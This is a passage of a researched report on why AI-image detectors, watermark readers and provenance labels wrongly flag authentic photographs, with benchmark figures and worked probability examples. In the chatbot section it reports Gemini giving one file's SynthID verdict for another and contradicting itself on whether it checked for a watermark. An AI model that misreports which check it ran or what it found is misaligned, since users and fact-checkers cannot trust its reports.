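| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose) | 1.57% | 60.00% |
| PE-518 (visual) | 1.72% | 22.83% |
| PGC (visual) | 14.58% | 15.50% |
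| FakeVLM (specialist) | 49.53% | 66.50% |

Of the 24 detectors, GLM had the lowest false positive rate and FakeVLM the highest. FakeVLM caught the most fakes but also flagged 316 of the 638 authentic photographs. PGC had a middling false positive rate, but it flagged authentic images almost as often as fakes, so its flags gave almost no information about whether an image was fake. PE-518 flagged few authentic photographs but missed more than three quarters of the fakes.

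GLM's 1.41% comes from nine errors in 638 photographs. If the photographs were independent of one another, that result would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.6% and 2.7%, so the ranking among the four or five detectors with the lowest false positive rates could easily be due to chance.

As a group, the general-purpose models had the lowest average false positive rate and the highest average recall. Their world knowledge may be part of the reason, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure to circulated images may have influenced the results. Such exposure would help a model classify a well-known press photograph but not a picture taken an hour ago.

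The sourcing of the authentic photographs limits what the benchmark can show. They came from 89 web pages on 34 sites, and five news sites (Australia's ABC, the American ABC News, CBS News, Time and the Guardian) supplied 565 of them. Photographer credits, editorial records or archives support their origin, so the labels are trustworthy. But most are publishers' own copies, and each page contributed about seven pictures on average. Photographs from one gallery may share a camera, an editor and export settings, so a detector may get many of them right or wrong together. The paper's confidence intervals therefore treat each page as a unit.

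The benchmark also has only one version of each authentic photograph. For 126 of the AI images, it has both the file as found, often a whole social media post, and a crop of the picture inside. It has no matching set of authentic photographs inside posts, and it does not test screenshotted, forwarded or re-saved copies of authentic photographs, which are the copies people tend to have when a picture is in dispute. Two copies of one real scene can get opposite verdicts, as had already happened with the photograph of a burned body from October 2023.

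Yu and colleagues also tested the ten visual detectors on older collections, including ITW-SM, which has 5,000 real photographs from social media. The average false positive rate on ITW-SM was about 16%, compared with 11.60% on the news photographs. Among the classifiers with lower false positive rates, PE-518 rose from 1.72% to 5.76% and B-Free from 3.13% to 9.40%. OmniAID's rate fell from 5.80% to 3.64%.

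Some detectors' false positive rates vary far more between image collections. A classifier called Effort flagged 14% of the authentic images in one collection and 98% in another. Because the rate depends on both the detector and the pictures tested, readers can't properly interpret a rate quoted by a company that doesn't describe the pictures.

### How a classifier learns the wrong difference

Training adjusts a classifier's internal settings many thousands of times so that its scores separate a large set of real images from a large set of synthetic ones. The procedure doesn't specify which differences between the sets matter. If an irrelevant feature separates them, relying on it improves the scores just as well as detecting actual traces of AI generation.

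File format is the best-documented example. In GenImage, a widely used training set, the real images are JPEG files and the synthetic ones are PNG files, which store pixels without losing detail. The synthetic images also come in only a few sizes. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on this set learn from compression and size. Such a detector treats the faint blocks left by JPEG compression as evidence that a picture is real, so it is more likely to label an authentic photograph synthetic when those blocks are missing or unfamiliar.

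Chameleon, a collection that researchers use to test detectors on images from the web, is an extreme case. Pandey (2026) noticed in *Déjà VAE* that all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector that used only width, labeling every image of any other width as AI-generated, would score almost perfectly on Chameleon but flag nearly every photograph on a news site. The detectors Pandey tested barely used this shortcut because they crop or resize every picture before analyzing it.

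Effort's 98% false positive rate may have a similar cause. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) explains that Synthbuster, the collection where Effort failed, stores both its real and its generated images without lossy compression. The version of Effort in the test was trained on images made by Stable Diffusion 1.4. If its real training pictures were JPEGs, as they are in GenImage, it would have classified uncompressed photographs as synthetic. It flagged nearly everything in Synthbuster, including 97% of the fakes. But AIDE, another classifier trained on GenImage, flagged only 6.5% of the same photographs, so the training set cannot be the whole explanation.

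Developers can reduce the problem by making the real and synthetic training images more alike. The synthetic images used to train B-Free were made from the real ones, so both sets show the same scenes. B-Free had the second-lowest false positive rate of the ten visual detectors on the news photographs, but its recall was only about 36%, and its false positive rate tripled on social media pictures.

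Detectors built without synthetic training images are still sensitive to file format. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a model that places images and sentences in the same mathematical space. They scored each picture by how far it lay in the direction from "a real image" to "an AI-generated image". Then they saved the same 80 photographs in 133 combinations of size and file format. A typical combination moved the scores by 0.91 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of scores among real photographs. WebP, a format common on websites, moved them about one standard deviation toward "generated". Screenshots, document pages and other real images that are not ordinary photographs scored between 0.8 and 3.6 standard deviations higher than photographs.

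A shift of one standard deviation can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose the scores of real photographs follow a bell curve and a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If someone saves the same photographs in a format that raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above the new average, and about 26% of the photographs exceed it. A viewer would probably not notice any change in the pictures. Xu and colleagues designed their own detector to estimate such shifts from real images and subtract them.

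### Compression, low resolution and blur

Pandey measured how false positives change when photographs lose quality. The study set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary photographs, then applied a mild blur to real test photographs and ran the detectors again. SimLBR, a classifier trained on 162,000 generated images, flagged 4.2% of the blurred photographs. AEROBLADE, which needs no training, flagged 48%.

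The difference comes from what AEROBLADE measures. Many image generators finish by passing their work through an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and the other rebuilds it. A picture that has already been through an autoencoder changes little the second time. AEROBLADE therefore puts each image through autoencoders and treats a small change as a sign that the image was AI-generated. A blurred photograph also changes little, because it has less fine detail to lose, so AEROBLADE wrongly flags it as generated.

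A trained classifier can also learn to treat smoothness as a sign that an image is fake. Pandey trained detectors on real photographs and autoencoder copies, which were slightly smoother. To prevent this error, Pandey added blurred photographs to the training set and labelled them real. Without them, one version's false positive rate on degraded photographs rose from 4.0% to 39.9%. That version also caught 8.6 percentage points more fakes on clean test images, so a developer who looked only at recall would have thought it was better.

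Even with the blurred examples, re-saving photographs at a lower JPEG quality raised the false positive rate of Pandey's detectors from the intended 5% to between 15% and 19%. These were research detectors tested on everyday photographs, so none of the figures is an estimate for commercial tools or war pictures. They do show that a threshold chosen on clean photographs can produce a higher false positive rate than intended on degraded ones.

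Low resolution makes real photographs harder to recognise because much of the evidence for a real camera is in fine detail, such as random sensor noise, which is averaged away when a picture is shrunk. PE-518 and PE-336 in *WildAIGC-Bench* have the same design, but PE-518 shrinks each picture to 518 pixels on a side and PE-336 shrinks it to 336. The false positive rate was 1.72% for PE-518 and 8.62% for PE-336, with about the same recall. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, told the NewsGuard auditors that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. Anatoly Kvitnitsky of AI or Not also blamed low image quality for some errors.

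New kinds of compression could increase false positives. JPEG AI, an image standard published in February 2025, uses neural networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the rebuilding leaves regular patterns similar to those in generated images. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, compressed authentic images this way and ran nine versions of existing detectors on them. At the strongest setting, all nine produced more false positives, and one detector's false positive rate rose from 3% to 96%. At a much gentler setting, that detector flagged 8% of the images, but another still flagged 97%, up from 13% on the original files.

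Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfake detection, told CJR in *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date when they have not been trained on new types of data. He was referring to new image generators, but the JPEG AI results suggest that detectors also need updating for new ways of saving real photographs.

Poor image quality does not always cause false positives. In experiments by Cannas and colleagues, ordinary JPEG compression had roughly the opposite effect from JPEG AI. RRDataset, introduced in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), includes images that were repeatedly shared on social media, scanned or re-photographed. The ten visual detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* flagged about 8% of RRDataset's authentic images on average, a smaller share than they flagged among the news photographs. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports a similar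 pattern for its own detector. It correctly classified between 85% and 92% of RRDataset's real images in every condition, but its recall on AI-generated images fell from 77% for original files to 45% for re-digitised ones.

The direction of the error probably depends on what the classifier has learned to detect. A classifier that relies on missing detail as a sign of AI is more likely to flag a blurred photograph. If it relies on the fine traces left by a generator, compression can make fakes look real by removing some of those traces. Users of commercial tools normally can't tell which kind they are using.

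### Smoke, darkness and software faults

Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told the auditors that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all lead to wrong flags and that "news images from conflict zones can often contain several of these qualities". This is plausible. Pictures of war often contain smoke, which hides texture and leaves large smooth areas. They are also often dark, and phones often smooth night pictures by removing noise in software. Either kind of picture may lack the irregular fine detail that helps a classifier recognise a camera photograph.

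But neither the audit nor *WildAIGC-Bench* compared smoky or night-time pictures with clear daytime ones, so there is little direct evidence that these conditions cause false flags. The nearest measurement is in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which combined three open detectors into one system and tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces. The system flagged 66 of the real faces and missed 40 of the synthetic ones. The images it got wrong were clearly more compressed than the rest. Brightness mattered only marginally, and sharpness and contrast had no effect. Portraits are a poor substitute for smoky or night-time news photographs, and the real and synthetic faces also differed in how their files had been compressed, which could exaggerate the role of compression. Still, compression is a better-supported explanation than lighting when a detector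 wrongly flags a war photograph.

Singh and colleagues also found that false positives can come from technical failures rather than from the picture itself. Their system combines scores from five detectors, and sometimes a detector fails to return one, for instance because it cannot decode the file. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real photograph, the system reported a 99.85% probability of AI. The component that combines the scores had not been trained on missing values and handled them badly. On one type of computer, a fault of this kind gave the same document a probability of 100% in one run and 2% in another. None of the 2,080 test images caused such a failure on its own, so it may be rare, but a user would see only a high percentage, with no sign of the failure.

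### Why a small retouch can trigger a flag

Many AI editing tools work on an autoencoder's compressed version of a picture. They change the part the user selected and then rebuild the whole picture. The rebuilt background looks the same to most people, but fine detail changes across the entire frame because the autoencoder keeps what it needs to reproduce the scene and drops most of the random sensor noise.

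Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether rebuilding a photograph with an autoencoder, without editing it, is enough to set off a detector. A research classifier called Corvi2023 flagged 1% of their real photographs, but 91% after the photographs had passed through the autoencoder. In another test, they had an AI tool edit part of each photograph, then restored the original content in that part but kept the rebuilt background. The classifier still flagged 88%, so it was reacting to the rebuilding and hardly at all to the invented content.

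This is a good but partial explanation for the audit's results on lightly retouched pictures, where the tools flagged between 27% and 93%. Ng said that even minor enhancements "will leave the trace of AI editing" and that ScamAI classifies such pictures as manipulated. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok may not all edit pictures this way, and the auditors also asked for visible changes to light and background. As with the AI-enhanced pictures from Kuwait and Minneapolis, the tools correctly flagged altered files, but the flags could mislead people about the scene.

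The photographer may not even know the image was retouched. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes phone cameras that apply generative AI as they take the picture. A digital zoom, for example, can sharpen a licence plate that the lens could not resolve, so the plate in the saved file may be partly invented. Such a file is the camera's unedited original, but it can still contain the traces that classifiers look for. The blurred background in the video of Netanyahu at a café may have been a milder case of camera software confusing a classifier.

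### Fewer wrong flags, more missed edits

Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the 15 authentic images in the NewsGuard audit and were the least likely to flag light retouching. They were also the worst at catching heavy edits, which changed what a picture appeared to document. Sightengine flagged only five of the 15 heavily edited images, while ScamAI caught 12, ZeroGPT 14 and AI or Not all 15. Hive's count fell between Sightengine's and ScamAI's.

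Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that the basic model is meant to flag pictures that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that the company sells more advanced models for lighter edits. The result therefore partly reflects what the basic model is designed to detect. But the auditors had designed these small edits to change the meaning of the picture, and the model still did not flag two thirds of them.

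AI or Not raised only one wrong flag and caught all the heavy edits, but it also flagged 87% of the lightly retouched copies. It appears to be good at detecting the use of AI but poor at distinguishing cosmetic changes from fabrications. Someone who wants a warning about any use of AI might prefer it, but it would give many misleading flags to a photo editor whose contributors routinely brighten their pictures with AI.

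*WildAIGC-Bench* includes 20 edited pictures with their original photographs, and these pairs suggest that adjusting a threshold would not solve the problem. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 detectors accepted both versions as real. PE-518, which had the lowest false positive rate of the ten classifiers, got no pair right. It scored the edited version higher than the original on only nine pairs, so no threshold could have flagged the edit and accepted the original on the other 11.

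Using a second detector has limited benefit because it also increases false positives. Yu and colleagues paired each visual detector with each general-purpose model and flagged an image if either did. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, the median pair caught about 9.4 percentage points more of the fakes and flagged about 9.0 points more of the authentic photographs.

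## Why do watermark checks and provenance labels flag real photographs?

Classifiers go by a picture's appearance, while watermark readers and provenance labels rely on a mark or record that software has put in the file. A photograph that has never been through an AI tool should have neither, so these methods ought to produce very few false positives.

Watermark readers produce very few false positives in Google's own tests. Outside those tests, a watermark reader may detect a watermark that is not there, or a chatbot may report the result for a different file. Sometimes the watermark is genuine because someone ran the photograph through an AI tool, but the label makes a trivial edit sound like a fabrication.

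### How a watermark reader decides

SynthID consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that Google trained together. The encoder adds a pattern to a finished image by slightly changing its pixels. The decoder scores any image on how strongly it seems to contain that pattern. During training, the decoder learns to distinguish images with the pattern from images without it, even when either kind has been cropped, compressed or otherwise altered. The encoder learns to make the pattern easy for the decoder to find but too faint for people to notice. The pattern also depends on the image, which makes it harder to copy from one image to another.

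The decoder is a kind of classifier, but its task is easier than that of Hive or Sightengine. It looks for a pattern that another network produced for it to detect, while those tools have to find whatever traces a generator happens to leave.

After training, the designer picks the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on a set of unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% to test SynthID-O, a version of the system that Google offers to partner companies. They took 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and altered them in 30 ways, such as rotating them, adding noise or overlaying text. SynthID-O found the watermark in 99.98% of marked images when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and in 99.72% when all were at their most severe. The classifiers in *WildAIGC-Bench* had far higher false positive rates and far lower recall, although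 the comparison favors the watermark reader because its recall covers only images that contain its watermark.

Other watermarks are less robust. At the same false positive rate, the seven competing systems that Gowal and colleagues tested detected about 66% to 91% of the marks after the images were altered in randomly varied ways. A company with one of the weaker systems might lower its threshold to catch more marked images, but it would then wrongly flag more real photographs.

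The designer can also let the watermark reader return no answer. The reader compares each new image's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked images. Suppose 2% of the unmarked images score at least as high as the new image, and 3% of the marked ones score as low or lower. If the designer tolerates an error rate of only 0.1% in either direction, both percentages are too high to rule out either possibility, and the reader should abstain. A tool that has to answer yes or no would still label the same image as marked or unmarked.

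### What the 0.1% figure covers

The 0.1% figure is the setting for the SynthID-O benchmark, not a measured error rate for the watermark reader people use through Gemini. Gowal and colleagues say more generally that they are interested in false positive rates far below 1%.

Even in the benchmark, 0.1% is the average false positive rate over the 30 alterations at their most severe. Averaging makes sense because a watermark reader has to use one threshold for every file, however the file has been altered. But the average can hide uneven results. If testers apply each alteration to 10,000 unmarked photographs, a 0.1% rate means 300 wrong flags among 300,000 altered copies. All 300 could come from a single alteration, which would then have a false positive rate of 3%, while the other 29 would have a rate of zero. Nothing suggests that SynthID-O's errors were this uneven, but if they were, a photographer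 whose editing resembled that alteration would face a rate well above 0.1%.

The statistical guarantee also fails if new images differ too much from the comparison images. Gowal and colleagues found that standard collections contain few black-and-white photographs, slow gradients or nearly uniform pictures, all of which are common online. They worried mainly that watermarks are harder to hide in such pictures or easier to lose, but a threshold chosen without these pictures could also produce more wrong flags than intended. Adding several altered copies of each image to the comparison set helps the watermark reader handle edited files, but raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The researchers say they have never seen the error rate rise this way in practice.

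Checking for more watermarks can also produce more false positives. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the website also recognises marks from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and South Korea's Kakao, with Apple to follow. If a detector ran five independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of unmarked images (1 − 0.999^5). Google can avoid this by making each test stricter, or by using one shared pattern and identifying the company from the payload, a short hidden message inside the watermark. Old versions of a watermark create a similar problem, because images that carry them stay in circulation and the detector has to keep checking for them.

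A false positive rate of 0.1% would still produce many errors at Google's scale. Google says it receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*. If every request concerned an image without a watermark, the detector would wrongly flag 1,000 images a day. Gowal and colleagues expect companies eventually to check most content shared on the web. At the same rate, a social media company that scanned 100 million unmarked uploads a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

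### A Swiss procession

In February 2026, Georg Berg, a journalist and photographer, uploaded one of his own pictures to Gemini. It shows four elderly, bearded men in the traditional costume of Swiss Alpine dairymen. Gemini answered, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI."

Berg (2026), in *Novel Vulnerability Report*, says he took the photograph in Canon's raw format and edited it in Adobe Lightroom. He adjusted the exposure and used masks, which restrict an adjustment to one part of the picture, to bring out the men. He says he used no generative AI and that the JPEG had valid Content Credentials listing his edits. If the record is as he describes, it is good evidence for his claim, because a history that begins with a camera's raw file makes an AI-generated original unlikely.

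Berg believes the masks' precise edges and the strong contrast in the beards and fabric created statistical patterns that SynthID misidentified as AI generation. He did not test this explanation, and it does not fit well with how SynthID works. Google trained the decoder to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones, not natural images from heavily edited ones. Masking could still have contributed, since neural networks can respond to unusual inputs in unexpected ways. But Berg says he discovered the explanation in his chat with Gemini, and a chatbot that receives a result from a watermark reader has no obvious way of determining what caused it. heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) repeated the explanation as fact without describing any test of its own.

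Another possible cause is that Gemini confused the original with a variant it had generated. Berg explains in *The original disappears* that he discovered the problem while using Gemini to generate variants of the photograph, and those variants would have contained Google's watermark. Schenk later showed that Gemini could report one file's result for another in the same chat. However, that fault repeated the first file's result, and Berg's log begins with the upload of his original, so it may not explain this case.

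To distinguish these explanations, someone could check the same JPEG in a new chat or on the standalone website. If the flag persisted, they could export the raw file with and without the masks and check both versions. Berg offered to send Google the raw file and the record of his edits.

Berg sent his report to Google's vulnerability programme for AI products and a minute later received the reply "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Most likely this means only that the programme, which deals with security flaws, does not treat a wrong flag as one. Berg took it to mean that Google accepts the wrong labelling of authentic photographs as a matter of policy, although he also says that the reply looked automated, mentioned irrelevant categories and did not address his evidence. The reply also described the issue as one of the most commonly reported. Berg concludes that many photographers have had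 the same experience, but the phrase could refer to a broader category, such as chatbots giving wrong answers.

He proposes that Google compare the watermark result with the file's Content Credentials before giving a verdict, which is sensible up to a point. Gowal and colleagues also expect watermarks and signed metadata to work together. At a minimum, Gemini could have shown Berg that the watermark and the credentials conflicted. Letting the credentials overrule the watermark automatically would be riskier, because someone can open an AI-generated image in Lightroom and get a truthful record of manual adjustments. Only a record that starts at the camera should count for much against a watermark.

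### Five politicians' pictures

Two weeks after Google opened its detector to everyone, Full Fact (2026) published its investigation of the five politicians' images that the tool had flagged and whose posters denied using AI. Full Fact's headline described the pictures as "apparently real", which is appropriately cautious because the original phone or camera files would be better evidence than denials, particularly if an assistant or photographer supplied the picture. Google's later update to the tool doesn't establish whether the pictures are real either, since the company could have changed the threshold, repaired the decoder or reworded the result, and each would suggest a different fault.

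Five wrong flags also aren't enough to calculate the detector's error rate without the number of images checked. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 5,000 unmarked pictures would produce five wrong flags on average. If a fact-checker found five in a few hundred politicians' posts, either the real rate would be well above 0.1% for that kind of picture or some of the posters would be mistaken about their files.

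Berg's case and Full Fact's investigation together make it likely that Google's checks sometimes flag photographs that no AI tool has generated or edited. They do not show how often this happens, or whether the decoder itself is the cause.

### When the chatbot reports the wrong result

Until October 2026, most people could check for Google's watermark only by asking a chatbot or using a feature in another Google product. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer.

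The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports a test of Gemini on two versions of an arrest picture. In January, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong crying. The Intercept gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two and that the third appeared to be the original.

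The Intercept published a story based on this answer. When Google said it could not reproduce the result, the reporters asked Gemini again. This time it did not mention SynthID, called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, it answered that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

Nobody seriously disputes that the picture was doctored, so this was not a false positive on an authentic image. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she had not cried, and the White House answered questions by saying "the memes will continue". But either the first answer reported a nonexistent watermark or the third missed a real one, and the reporters had no other public tool to find out which. The second answer probably came from Gemini's own judgment of the picture, although the reporters had asked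 for SynthID by name.

The fault that Schenk found was much easier to reproduce. He used a Gemini-generated picture of a robot, a phone photograph of a fact-checker, and a short video of each. He opened four chats and uploaded two files in each, starting with a different file each time. In two chats he uploaded an AI-generated file and then an authentic one, and in the other two he reversed the order. Gemini always gave the second file the same verdict as the first, which produced two false positives and two missed watermarks. His colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it also occurred when the first file was an image and the second a video.

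Before each answer, Gemini briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a verification tool, so users could reasonably think it had checked the new file. Even a decoder with no false positives would not have helped if Gemini reported its result for the wrong picture.

This fault was particularly bad for careful people, such as fact-checkers comparing a doctored news photograph with the original. If the doctored copy had Google's watermark and they uploaded it to the chat first, Gemini would have flagged the original as well. A screenshot of only the second answer would have looked like any other result.

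Schenk recommended starting a new chat for each file until Google fixed the problem, and his own tests later appeared to confirm the fix. He also suggested that the fault came from putting the detector inside a chatbot, pointing to OpenAI, which offers its reader as a separate website. Google now has a standalone website too, but it still offers checks through Gemini, Search and Chrome. People had used the check in Gemini 50 million times before Google began extending it to Search and Chrome, according to a daily.dev summary of a Google post. A reporting fault in even a small share of those checks could have produced far more wrong flags than the decoder's own errors.

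### "Made with AI"

A label based on metadata can start from a field in the image file called the digital source type. The field has one value for pictures created by a generative model and another for pictures that combine AI-generated parts with other material. Removing a speck of dust with a generative tool may produce the second value, and so may adding a missile to an empty sky. The field records the kind of tool used, but not whether the edit changed the meaning of the picture.

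Meta's 2024 "Made with AI" label omitted even the distinction recorded in the metadata. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on one of his own photographs and told TechCrunch that he suspected Adobe's cropping tool. If he was right, using the tool had added a signal to the file without his knowledge.

Meta's new wording, "AI info", is harder to call false because it doesn't specify whether AI invented the scene, brightened it or removed some dust. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move the label into a post's menu when its systems detected that someone had only edited the picture with AI, and keep it more visible on generated pictures.

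This change helps photographers who lightly retouch their pictures, but it also makes the label less visible on harmful edits. Under Meta's rule, the sharpened picture of Alex Pretti would fall into the same category as a photograph whose owner had removed some dust, and the metadata offered no way to separate the two cases.

Labels based on metadata also affect users unevenly. Gowal and colleagues point out that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately, so a photographer who preserves a complete editing record may get an AI label, while someone who spreads a fake through screenshots may not. Watermarks survive more handling, but EBU Spotlight reports that people have also created tools that they say remove SynthID. As deceptive users learn to avoid the marks, a larger share of the remaining labels will go to people who had nothing to hide.

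Metadata can also help show that a photograph is real. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone with built-in Content Credentials, and Meta plans to label pictures on Instagram whose credentials show that a camera captured them, according to the summary on daily.dev. Such a label could help a photographer contest a mistaken flag. But most phones in use are older, and the credentials have to survive until the picture reaches Instagram. So a missing camera label would be very weak evidence that a picture is fake, especially if witnesses have shared it through messaging apps.

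### Marking a real photograph on purpose

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial AI edit and circulate the edited copy. Detectors may then correctly report that AI altered the file, and viewers may conclude that the whole scene is fake. Microsoft calls this a reversal attack in its 2026 report on media authentication.

A reversal attack differs from forgery, in which an attacker imitates a watermark without using the tool that normally adds it. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as one of the main threats to SynthID, because it could attribute an incriminating picture to the wrong source. They suggest that a company could check both that the watermark in a suspicious image contains the right payload and that the image matches the stored summary of something the company's AI produced. An image with a forged watermark should fail the second check. The edited copy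 from a reversal attack passes both, because the company's AI really did produce it.

More informative watermarks might help. SynthID-O's payload can hold 136 bits, and in principle one of them could record that a user had uploaded an existing picture for editing. Gowal and colleagues also list watermarks that cover only part of an item as a subject for future work. But knowing that someone edited a photograph, or even which part they edited, is not enough to decide whether the edit mattered. To judge that, an investigator needs an earlier copy, such as the blurry picture from Kuwait that AFP found on Telegram.

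The detector cannot determine why someone edited a picture. The people who sharpened the Kuwait and Minneapolis pictures may simply have wanted a clearer view, and there is no evidence that they wanted to discredit the originals. Their files would have set off a watermark reader just as a hostile edit would.

The risk grows when a company also matches new uploads against pictures it has already labelled. In a reversal attack, the edited copy may be almost identical to the original, so a loose matching system could give both an AI label, even though no AI tool had ever touched the original. In 2024, Meta's system put the same label on the original photograph of Trump's raised fist and an edited copy, even though the faces in the copy had been altered. A copy with only a trivial edit could be even harder to distinguish from the original.

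## How likely is a flagged image to be fake?

The probability that a flagged image is fake is called the flag's predictive value. It can be low even when the detector rarely flags authentic images.

### From error rates to a probability

Of the 24 detectors that Yu and colleagues tested on news pictures, Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best overall balance of errors, with recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1.57%. Suppose it checks 10,000 images of a major event, 5% of which are fake. It would flag 300 of the 500 fakes and about 149 of the 9,500 authentic images. Of those 449 flags, 300 are correct, so a flagged image has a 67% chance of being fake.

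If only 1% of the images are fake, the detector flags 60 of the 100 fakes and about 155 of the 9,900 authentic images, so a flagged image has a 28% chance of being fake. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but the chance is lower than before because the set contains far fewer fakes and slightly more authentic images.

Bayes' rule expresses this as a formula. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

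predictive value = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the check × *R*/*F*

At a 5% base rate there is one fake for every 19 authentic images, so the odds that an image is fake are 1 to 19 before the check. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, *R*/*F* is 60/1.57, or about 38. A flag therefore raises the odds to 38 to 19, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67%. At a 1% base rate, a flag raises the odds only to 38 to 99.

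The likelihood ratio, *R*/*F*, measures how strongly a flag indicates that an image is fake. The ten visual detectors in the benchmark averaged 27.62% recall and an 11.60% false positive rate. A detector with those rates has a ratio of only 2.4, so at a 5% base rate, an image it flags has an 11% chance of being fake. PGC, one of the ten, has a ratio of just 1.06.

| Share of checked images that are fake | Chance that a flagged image is fake: Gemini-3.8-Flash | Same, with the visual detectors' average rates |
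|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 28% | 2% |
| 5% | 67% | 11% |
| 15% | 87% | 30% |
| 33% | 95% | 54% |
| 50% | 97% | 70% |

At the visual detectors' average error rates, a flagged image is more likely to be real than fake unless more than about 30% of the checked images are fake. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, that threshold is about 2.5%.

Benchmarks can make flags look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, 360 of the 370 images that Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged were fakes (97%). But the researchers had collected 600 fakes and 638 authentic photographs, so the 97% applies only to people who check a mix that is also nearly half fake.

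The 67% figure is also imprecise, because the 1.57% rate comes from only ten errors. If the photographs were independent, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.75% to 2.9%, and the predictive value at a 5% base rate would range from just over 50% to about 80%. The predictive value could be lower still for a picture that has passed through several messaging apps. If compression raised the false positive rate to 5% and left recall unchanged, it would be 39%.

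When fakes are rare, reducing false positives usually raises the predictive value more than catching more fakes does. At a 5% base rate, raising recall from 60% to 100% would increase the predictive value from 67% to 77%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 80%.

### What share of the images is fake?

There seems to be no published figure for the share of fakes among all the images that people see or check during a major event. The nearest data come from fact-checkers. In June 2026, 32 fact-checking organisations in the European Union and Norway published 1,361 articles, and 210 of them (15%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI, according to the monthly count by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) in *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers a worldwide sample, counted AI in 313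 of 943 claims (33%) in March.

Neither percentage is the base rate that the formula requires. Both samples include claims that involve no image. Fact-checkers also tend to write about false claims and rarely about authentic pictures with accurate captions, which makes fakes look more common than they are among the pictures people see. On the other hand, one article may cover a fake that thousands of accounts have posted, so counting articles can understate how often people see fakes.

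These shares have also changed a lot over time. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of 135,838 fact-checks, found that AI-generated content was rare until spring 2023 and then increased sharply. Even so, the most common image manipulation was a false claim about what a picture showed, often with the picture itself unmodified. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) likewise found that fake images were a low and stable share of the images that fact-checkers verified. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa later reviewed 1,294 fact-checks and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Elections, wars and coups were the most frequent subjects. A base rate estimated from 2023 data is therefore probably too low today.

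The evidence is mixed on whether a war raises the base rate. In February 2026, AI was involved in 278 of the 802 claims in ImageWhisperer's sample, or 35%. In March, the first full month of the Iran war, the share was slightly lower because AI cases rose by 13% while other false claims rose by 20%. The most common type of claim that month was old media in a new context. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes a similar mixture in the first days of the war, when people shared recycled images and video game footage as well as AI-generated combat scenes.

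If a detector flags a recycled photograph of an old explosion as AI-generated, the flag is wrong even though the post is misleading. So a war can bring a wave of false posts without an equal rise in the share of AI fakes. (Video game footage is harder to classify, because it is synthetic but no AI image generator made it.)

Sam Gregory of WITNESS had a different impression, estimating in March that AI content had grown within a year from a small percentage of what fact-checkers handle to "potentially" a majority in the Middle East conflicts, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). EDMO's *AI and more shaping Gulf war perceptions in Europe* (2026) also describes an unprecedented flood of AI-generated videos, but gives no figure.

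Gregory's impression could be right even though the worldwide share did not rise. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that 39% of European fact-checks in March concerned the war. If half of those involved AI, they would make up about 20% of all fact-checks, well within the 33% overall AI share that ImageWhisperer found.

The mix also changes quickly. The war's share of European fact-checks fell to 11% in April, according to EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026), and to 1% in June. The AI share rose by four points between May and June, which EDMO attributed to a fashion for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup. June's 15% would therefore be a poor guide to whether a new photograph from Iran is AI-generated.

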